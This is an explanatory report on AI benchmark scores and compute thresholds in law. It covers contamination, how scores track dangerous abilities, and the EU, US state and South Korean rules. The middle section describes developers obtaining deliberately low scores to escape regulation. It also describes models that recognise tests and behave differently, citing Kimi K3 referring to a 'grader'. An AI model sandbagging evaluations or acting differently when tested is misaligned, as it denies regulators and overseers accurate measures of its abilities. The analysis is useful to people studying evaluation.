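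Outsiders can't check a secret test. OpenAI found the faulty tasks in both SWE-bench versions because it could read them. If 30% of a secret benchmark's tasks were broken, perhaps only its owner could notice, and the owner may earn money from the companies it tests. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the face recognition tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also keeps its test data secret but is widely trusted as a neutral government body.

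Another defence is to replace the questions regularly. DeepSWE, for example, uses 113 tasks written from scratch, which agents attempt without internet access. But *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) warns that a recent publication date doesn't guarantee a clean test, since a new question may closely resemble older material. Frequent replacement also makes scores from different years hard to compare, as the revisions of the AA Index show.

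Some benchmark makers publish part of a test and keep the rest secret. If a model scores 80% on the public part and 65% on the secret part, memorised answers could explain the 15-point gap. Artificial Analysis uses only secret tasks for AutomationBench-AA, so memorised answers to the public tasks don't directly count towards its score. But keeping tasks secret doesn't rule out tuning. In the MuSR experiment, training on one half of the test raised scores on both halves by about 20 points, which would have left no gap. A secret test by different authors, in a different format, would be a better check for tuning.

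For a score with legal consequences, the best compromise is probably a secret test run by a body that sells nothing to developers. That body would allow few attempts and publish questions once it stopped using them, so outsiders could check past decisions without spoiling the current test. Zhang and colleagues similarly promised to publish GSM1k once three independently developed open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest.

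### When companies want a low score

These defences guard against inflated scores. Where a high score triggers an expensive legal duty, a score inflated by contamination is the less dangerous error, because it may subject a harmless model to unnecessary scrutiny. Regulators would have more reason to fear that a capable model scores too low and escapes the duty.

A company might get such a score without doing anything dishonest. Under Cursor's restrictions, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 74.4% of SWE-bench Multilingual at its lowest effort setting and 82.0% at its highest. If a rule set the threshold at 80% without specifying the effort setting, the company could put the model on either side by choosing the setting. Scores can also be too low by accident. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their testing software cut some models off before they had finished reasoning, so they raised the limit from 256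 tokens to 1,000. A company that wanted a low score would have had little reason to look for this problem.

Weak elicitation is also harder to prove than a leak. Outsiders can cite a model's recitation of test questions as evidence of a leak, but they can't easily tell whether a poor result comes from a half-hearted test or a weak model. Even correcting for contamination could let a model escape a threshold. Marking every recited question wrong is cautious when a company is advertising its score, but it would lower ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6%, well below a threshold of 80%.

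A model may also behave differently during a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a test may stop predicting a model's behaviour in real use if the model recognises the test and acts on that knowledge. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* found that Kimi K3 often referred to a "grader" in biology tasks, even when there was none. This shows that a model can treat a task as a test without anyone telling it to, though it is not evidence that Kimi K3 deliberately did badly.

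The desire to impress customers partly deters companies from understating their models' scores to regulators. A company that advertises a score of 82% will struggle to convince a regulator that 74% is the best its model can do. This deterrent doesn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally and never advertises.

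## Whether a general score tracks dangerous abilities

Even if the test questions haven't leaked and the testing was thorough, a general score is a poor safety threshold unless it rises with the harm a model could do. The case for using a general score assumes that AI abilities rise together, that dangerous abilities are among them, and that few models stray far from this pattern.

### Do abilities rise together?

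Researchers usually test this with principal component analysis or the closely related factor analysis. They put all the benchmarks on a common scale and look for the one weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. If *b* benchmarks all have the same correlation *r* with each other, this first component captures the following share of the variance:

(1 + (*b* − 1)*r*) / *b*

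For 12 unrelated benchmarks, the share would be 1/12, or about 8%. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all 12 of the benchmarks studied. Each entry was a model at one effort setting. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives a share of 81%. The actual share was 79.4%.

The share of variance in test scores that a single general factor explains depends on which models and tests are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found only about half in the data behind the ECI, which include tests of vision and computer use. An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found no dominant factor. Comprehension accounted for 33%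 of the variance, language modelling for 31% and reasoning for 17%.

There is less agreement about the second component. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), it reflects mathematics and programming. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, it accounts for 7% of the variance and separates school mathematics and simple programming from harder science and mathematics. Epoch AI's second component is highest for models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". This component was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce.

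Part of the common factor reflects when models were released. Newer models are better at almost everything, so two tests with little else in common will still correlate if the sample includes both old and new models. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor on an older leaderboard seemed to be a proxy for model size. The effect of release date hardly matters to a regulator who wants to separate this year's models from those of 2023, but it matters a lot to one comparing models released in the same month.

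Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. One is that a single underlying ability drives performance on all kinds of tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. The other is that the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. The benchmark data would look much the same either way. The difference matters for safety because, under the second explanation, a developer could build a model that is excellent at one dangerous task and mediocre at the rest. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second.

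### Do dangerous abilities rise with the rest?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether "safety" benchmarks measure safety or just general ability. If they measure general ability, a company can present a more capable model as safer, which the researchers call safetywashing. They gave each of 26 chat models a general score, the first principal component of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and compared how the models ranked on that score and on each safety benchmark.

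One of these benchmarks was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computer systems. The more a model knew in general, the more of this hazardous knowledge it had:

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
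| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Ren and colleagues print these figures with a minus sign because they count hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety. For comparison, two ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. Hazardous knowledge therefore seems to be part of general knowledge.

These correlations probably overstate how well a general score separates the leading models. The 26 models ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of early 2024, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that such wide ranges raise correlations. If a regulator compared only models spanning a third of that range, with the same scatter around the trend, a correlation of 0.88 would fall to about 0.52.

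WMDP also resembles MMLU in form, so some of the agreement may come from skill at multiple-choice questions. A model that knows the right answer may still be unable to guide someone through a laboratory procedure, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that written tests may not predict laboratory performance. *FUSE* (2026) found a correlation of 0.47 between 12 models' knowledge of biology and chemistry and the severity of their harmful answers, but with so few models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.22 to 0.85. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how badly a small sample can mislead, since its correlation between MMLU and one measure of agent safety fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for all 20.

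Practical tasks also provide evidence for cybersecurity. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. The two rates could be similar for unrelated reasons, but hacking and software engineering use many of the same skills. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees hacking ability as a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

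AI research is another ability that worries safety researchers, because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of its successors. The best evidence that a general score tracks this ability is indirect. Ho and colleagues' ability estimates predicted METR's task lengths well, and METR's tasks are mostly software work. The tasks do not test whether a model can choose a promising research question.

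### Models that break the pattern

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, had general scores close to those of the best American models but was much weaker at hacking. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious thing an attacker can do with such a flaw, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest models, according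 to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Part of this mismatch may come from the general scores. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial ECI that places the model on the existing trend for Chinese models, and thinks the model does better on benchmarks than in practical use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, as a possible cause. A threshold based on Arena scores would still have treated Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol alike.

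Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example of a model with unusually strong hacking ability. Anthropic said in April 2026 that the model was a leap forward in both finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each claim.

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to models' Cyber ECI scores on exploits since early 2025, using about 15 benchmarks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Because the intervals overlap, the exact gap between the two models is somewhat uncertain.

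Other analysts saw no jump. *How good is Mythos?* points out that the model's score on CyberGym, a test of triggering known flaws, was almost exactly on trend, at 83.1% against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI considers CyberGym close to saturated, which would hide a real difference. Some comparisons also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger, so results published under the same model name can reflect different abilities.

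The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. However, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the security company XBOW found the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws, as earlier models were, and that its clearest advantages are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

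A model can be ahead of the cybersecurity trend without being better at cybersecurity than its general score would suggest. A model that was seven months early in everything would look the same on Epoch AI's chart. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* finds no break in the trend after allowing for the model's larger size and the time since earlier models. Mythos Preview therefore shows that a rule based on past trends can take effect too late. Kimi K3 is the clearer example of a model whose dangerous abilities don't match its general abilities.

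Developers can also deliberately weaken a model's dangerous abilities while largely preserving its general ones, using "unlearning" methods that suppress particular knowledge. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), one such method cut a small model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 43.1% to 26.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%, so a general index would have rated the two versions almost the same.

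Specialised models with low general scores are more worrying for a regulator. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. A model trained on DNA sequences might help design a pathogen, but it can't take a test like MMLU, so it would have no general score. In cybersecurity, *Hephaestus* (2026) mentions a specialised model built on Llama 3.1, a general model from 2024 that is now far behind the leaders. A general score is therefore the wrong way to find out whether a specialised model is dangerous, though these examples don't show that any existing one is.

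### Safeguards, tools, access and users

Risk also depends on the safeguards added to a model after training, so a capability index can rank the safer of two models as the more dangerous. Imagine that criminals make 1,000 attempts to use each model for an attack. The stronger model could carry out half of the attacks, but its safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, so five attacks succeed. The weaker model could carry out only a tenth of the attacks, but it has no safeguards, so 100 succeed.

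Models with similar knowledge of a dangerous subject can differ in how often they comply with dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) tested two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, on questions about dangerous chemistry. Both answered 70% to 75% correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10% to 15%. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' Arena scores with how safely they behaved when they had the means to do harm, and found a correlation of only about 0.10.

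A closed model and an open-weights model with the same score can pose very different risks, because anyone who downloads the open one can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open models from 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

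A model's abilities also depend on its tools and computing time. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its standard hacking tests to compare results over time, but allows up to 100 million in its network simulations and expects newer models would do better with even more. A smaller, cheaper model can find flaws as well as the leading ones if the user provides more scaffolding (software that divides up the work and runs tools), according to Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A skilled attacker may therefore get more from a mediocre model than a novice would from a better one.

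Cheaper models let attackers try more often. UK AISI estimated that a full attempt at its network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Claude, an attacker could make 71 with DeepSeek. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. The extra attempts would help much less if the model always got stuck at the same step.

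Finally, the number of people who can use a model affects the number of attempted attacks. In spring 2026, only selected organisations could use Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5, which was slightly weaker but had similar results on some of UK AISI's tests, was generally available, so far more potential attackers could use it.

### A general score as a first filter

A score that can't measure risk may still help decide which models to test for it. Suppose a regulator wants to find the tenth of models with the greatest dangerous ability, and gives specific tests only to those with the highest general scores. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the share of dangerous models that escape testing depends on the correlation and on how many models the regulator tests:

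| Correlation | Missed when testing the top 10% | Missed when testing the top 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | about 35% | about 4% |
| 0.52 | about 66% | about 33% |

Testing three times as many models removes almost all the misses if the correlation is as high as Ren and colleagues found across a wide range of models. If it is lower, which is more realistic for a group of similar models, a third still go undetected. A general score therefore works well for clearing models far behind the frontier but poorly for choosing among those near it. The sensible design is a low threshold that leads only to further testing.

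The Frontier Model Forum describes two further steps for when a comparison with older, safe models isn't enough to clear a new one. The developer first tests for "bottlenecks", the skills that experts think a novice lacks and would need to cause serious harm, such as carrying out a laboratory protocol. The developer needs to simulate larger parts of an attack only if the model can supply those skills.

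Even comparisons with older models work better with tests from the relevant field. Meta used biology tests rather than general scores to assess the biological risk of Code World Model, a model specialised in programming. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) finds that the model did no better on these tests than similar open models. Specific tests also need well-chosen thresholds. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every model tested beat the human experts' reference score on a test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, so a threshold at expert level would have flagged them all.

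Specialised models need separate criteria for testing, based on their training data or purpose. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company framework that uses public biology benchmarks as a preliminary check on language models, but assesses models trained on DNA, proteins or chemical molecules by how well they predict biological interactions. In-depth tests then examine whether these specialised models can help design harmful substances.

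## Compute thresholds in law and how they drift from capability

Regulators can look up a model's general capability score only after the model has been trained and tested. Lawmakers in the European Union, three American states and South Korea have instead based legal thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which developers know earlier.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the text in force in late July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Regulators can establish this with technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", but they presume it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also decide that a model has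 equivalent capabilities or impact, even if its training used less compute. A warning from a panel of scientific experts can prompt such a decision.

For these decisions, the Commission has to consider a list of criteria. Prighter's *Annex XIII* begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The list also includes benchmark results and other evaluations, the model's autonomy and tools, and its number of users. Benchmarks are therefore part of both routes, but the Act doesn't name any benchmark or specify a score.

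A company whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It can then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A company that wants an exemption therefore benefits from low benchmark scores.

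The guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July include an annex on training compute and also cover the much larger group of general-purpose models that have only basic duties. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* puts a model in this group if it can generate language and its training used more than 10²³ FLOP. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. A model built only to transcribe speech is excluded however much compute its training used.

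A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Few companies that adapt a model to their own documents will come near this amount.

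### The American states and South Korea

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of "frontier model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a broadly trained, general model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

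In California, a frontier developer's duties depend partly on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Only large developers, as defined by revenue, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The bill's fines of up to $1 million per violation also apply only to large developers. A well-funded new company with no revenue could therefore train the world's largest model and still have only the lighter duties.

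New York first took a different approach. Its law, signed in December 2025, covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, as well as any model distilled from one that met both conditions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that an amendment in March removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. The cost condition would have weakened the law as chips improved, because a developer could eventually have bought 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million. Removing the distillation clause created a gap, discussed below.

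South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute. To qualify, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose risks that could significantly affect people's safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

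| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Duty to review the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | Company can contest; Commission can designate models below the line | Commission must amend the threshold "when necessary" |
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Revenue over $500 million for the full duties | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ | Same revenue test | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended updates |
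| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ | Same revenue test | Yearly report from 2029, with any recommended updates |
| South Korea | At least 10²⁶ | Cutting-edge technology and level of risk | – |

New York's review dates come from the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and Illinois's come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's duties begin in January 2027, and Illinois requires safety frameworks and independent audits from January 2028.

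### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the EU threshold and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, without a new law. The news service MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption.

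In February 2026, the Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi (2026) warned that tens of models would soon pass a threshold set for 2023 technology. In late July, after the EU had amended other parts of the Act, the threshold was still 10²⁵. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules a few days later.

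American state agencies can only advise on changing these thresholds. An earlier version of the California bill let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The California State Assembly lists removing this power among several changes that answered opponents' concerns. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates every year, and the legislature must pass a law to adopt them. This protects developers from sudden changes, but the threshold may lag behind the technology.

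### How to estimate training compute

The rule of thumb that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token follows from the way training works. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs

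6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is just over the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only those active parameters count in the formula.

An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40% of that speed during training. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations in 29 days and 10²⁶ in about nine and a half months. If the company reports a much lower total than its chips and training time imply, the inspector can ask why.

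Reinforcement learning makes the count less straightforward. For example, pretraining a model with 150 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then writes a trillion tokens of attempted solutions during reinforcement learning, learning from them adds 0.9 × 10²⁴, for a total of 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold. Writing them takes two more operations per parameter per token, or 0.3 × 10²⁴, which brings the total to 10.2 × 10²⁴, just above the threshold.

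The European Commission's *Recital 111* counts computation for activities meant to improve a model before release, including producing synthetic training data. The attempts should therefore count, which would put the model over the threshold. The American statutes include computing for "reinforcement learning" but don't specify whether this covers both steps.

### The case for compute

The best-known defence of compute thresholds is *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. They argue that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, is easy to quantify, and lets regulators act early and outsiders check the figure. But they think regulators need evaluations of the model itself, not compute, to decide which safety measures a developer has to take.

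The clearest advantage of compute thresholds is timing. Pinsent Masons, citing the AI Act's recitals, notes that developers allocate compute before they start training, so they should know in advance whether they will cross the threshold.

California's bill directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria. It is also easier to verify than a benchmark score in one respect, because a company can lower its score by putting less effort into a test but can't hide thousands of chips from its cloud provider or electricity supplier.

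Outsiders without legal powers have a harder time determining which models exceed a compute threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported in July 2025 that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and another 126 that might be. If all 126 were above the threshold, they would make up 39% of the total. A regulator could settle many of these cases by demanding the developers' records, so the uncertainty is a stronger objection to public monitoring than to a legal threshold.

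There is also some evidence that training compute correlates with dangerous abilities. In the study by Ren and colleagues, hazardous knowledge correlated with training compute at least as closely as with a general capability score, though this doesn't show that compute can rank today's leading models.

### Why the same compute buys more ability each year

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a study by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. If the trend continued for three years after the end of 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the Act, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model of that time with far less compute:

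| Halving time | Compute needed three years later |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 5 months | 6.8 × 10²² FLOP |

At the fastest rate, the new model would fall below even the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. Ho and colleagues, who introduced the method behind the ECI in 2025, estimated somewhat faster efficiency gains than earlier work had.

Other research from 2025 suggests that such trends don't apply equally to all models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the field's innovations on small models and could explain only a small part of the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with compute. Small models had therefore improved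 much more slowly than the overall trend implied. This makes the two lower rows of the table less likely for small developers, though it doesn't remove the drift.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. The EU presumption therefore covered Llama but not DeepSeek-V3, even though DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison.

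Distillation can widen the gap between training compute and capability. A student model with 20 billion parameters that learns from 5 trillion tokens needs only 6 × 10²³ FLOP, even if a far larger teacher model wrote much of the text. New York's original clause would have covered the student because of its teacher, but it would also have classed any distilled model as a frontier model, however small and weak. Under the amended law, the student's training compute is less than a hundredth of the threshold.

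Training after pretraining can also change a model's ability greatly with relatively little compute, so two models with equal pretraining may differ widely. The American laws count this later compute, but a FLOP spent teaching a model to solve programming problems does not necessarily have the same effect as one spent on predicting text. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) named reinforcement learning, distillation and greater efficiency as threats to the EU threshold months after the Act entered into force.

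None of these laws counts the computing time that users give a finished model. A compute threshold treats Claude Opus 4.8 as one model at its lowest and highest effort settings, although its test scores differ between them. Leaving out users' computing time is convenient for a law that places duties on developers, but the threshold then misses part of what an attacker with a large budget could do.

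### How many models are over each line

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) said that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, and that this could change. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Published counts of models above the American threshold of 10²⁶ disagree. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) counted "only a handful" in July and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that no current model meets the threshold, and that it is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The gap can't be that large if Epoch AI's count is even roughly correct, because 10²⁶ is only ten times 10²⁵.

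If the number of models grows from 30 to 200 in three years, it will nearly double every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning similarly forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. They also tried a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year.

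The fixed thresholds therefore cover more and more models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing efficient models that are becoming as capable as those the lawmakers had in mind. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, as France and Germany want, would reduce the first problem but worsen the second. A threshold that rises with the largest training runs has the same weakness. It suits a law about the most advanced models, such as California's, better than a law about a fixed level of danger.

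California's legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings. It wrote that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require another law.

### The case against compute

Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, goes further in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the thresholds governments have adopted will probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends that they adjust them as the field changes and use an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

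Much of the disagreement with Heim and Koessler depends on what the law does when a model crosses the compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 is a serious problem for a law that treats every model below the threshold as safe. It is a smaller problem if compute only decides which developers have to report to a regulator, and the regulator can also examine other models. The EU can designate models below the threshold, which makes its system closer to the one Heim and Koessler defend. The American state laws give regulators no such power, so they depend more on the threshold being right.

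Efficiency gains may let a small developer match the frontier of two years ago with little compute, but the leading companies can use the same methods on a far larger scale. Compute could therefore remain a good way to identify the companies at the frontier long after 10²⁵ FLOP has stopped corresponding to any particular ability.

In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), the American think tank ITIF objects that the country's rules measure the wrong thing. It calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and prefers oversight based on performance. That would be fairer to a large but harmless model, but it would bring back the expense of testing every model the law might cover.

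### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws cover the companies developing the most advanced AI rather than individual models. A law could apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year. The company would then have duties for all its relevant work, including models it uses only internally, whether its latest gains came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or more computing time for users.

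Such a rule would suit risks that come from how a company operates, such as poor security for model parameters or careless use of AI in its own research. A company is also easier to identify than a model that changes every few weeks. But a spending threshold, like a compute threshold, would miss a small company that distils a dangerous model cheaply. It could also cover a large company whose research has nothing to do with dangerous abilities, unless the law defined the relevant spending carefully.

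The American state laws combine a compute threshold with a $500 million test of company revenue. The revenue test applies only to developers that have already crossed the compute threshold, so a company with $10 billion in revenue and a very capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under these laws. Once a company qualifies, many of its duties concern the whole organisation, such as its internal governance and cybersecurity.

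For now, the choice between a threshold based on compute and one based on research spending would make little difference to the best-known developers. Brookings estimates that California's law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and a research-spending threshold would almost certainly cover the same five. The choice would matter more for new companies with plenty of chips but little revenue, and for efficient developers such as DeepSeek.

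### Benchmarks in law, but no named index

None of these five laws names the AA Index, the ECI, Arena or any other composite index. The EU Act comes closest by referring to benchmarks, but it doesn't specify which tests count or what score would be too high.

The US federal government has a benchmark threshold that the public can't see. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, required agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. President Biden's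 2023 order, since rescinded, had used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for some of its requirements.

Direct tests of hacking ability avoid much of the drift in compute thresholds, but secrecy creates other problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

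Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues proposed a composite score that the EU could use to identify high-impact capabilities, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Commission's research centre published the study, which has no legal force. Their method combines several benchmarks, weighted by principal component analysis, and compares the result with a reference model chosen by the regulator. They suggest updating the method every six months and guarding against companies that deliberately score badly.

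Two of their examples show why the updates would be necessary. GPQA Diamond is now saturated, and HumanEval's questions have leaked. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. Until the Commission specifies benchmarks or criteria, the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is the only number a developer can use to check whether its model is covered.

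## Where capability scores already guide decisions

No law names a composite index, but companies and governments already consult capability scores when deciding how to treat a model. Anthropic has documented its use of them in unusual detail. In April 2026, it used the AECI, its internal version of the ECI, as part of the evidence for judging whether Claude Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

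### Anthropic's test for faster progress

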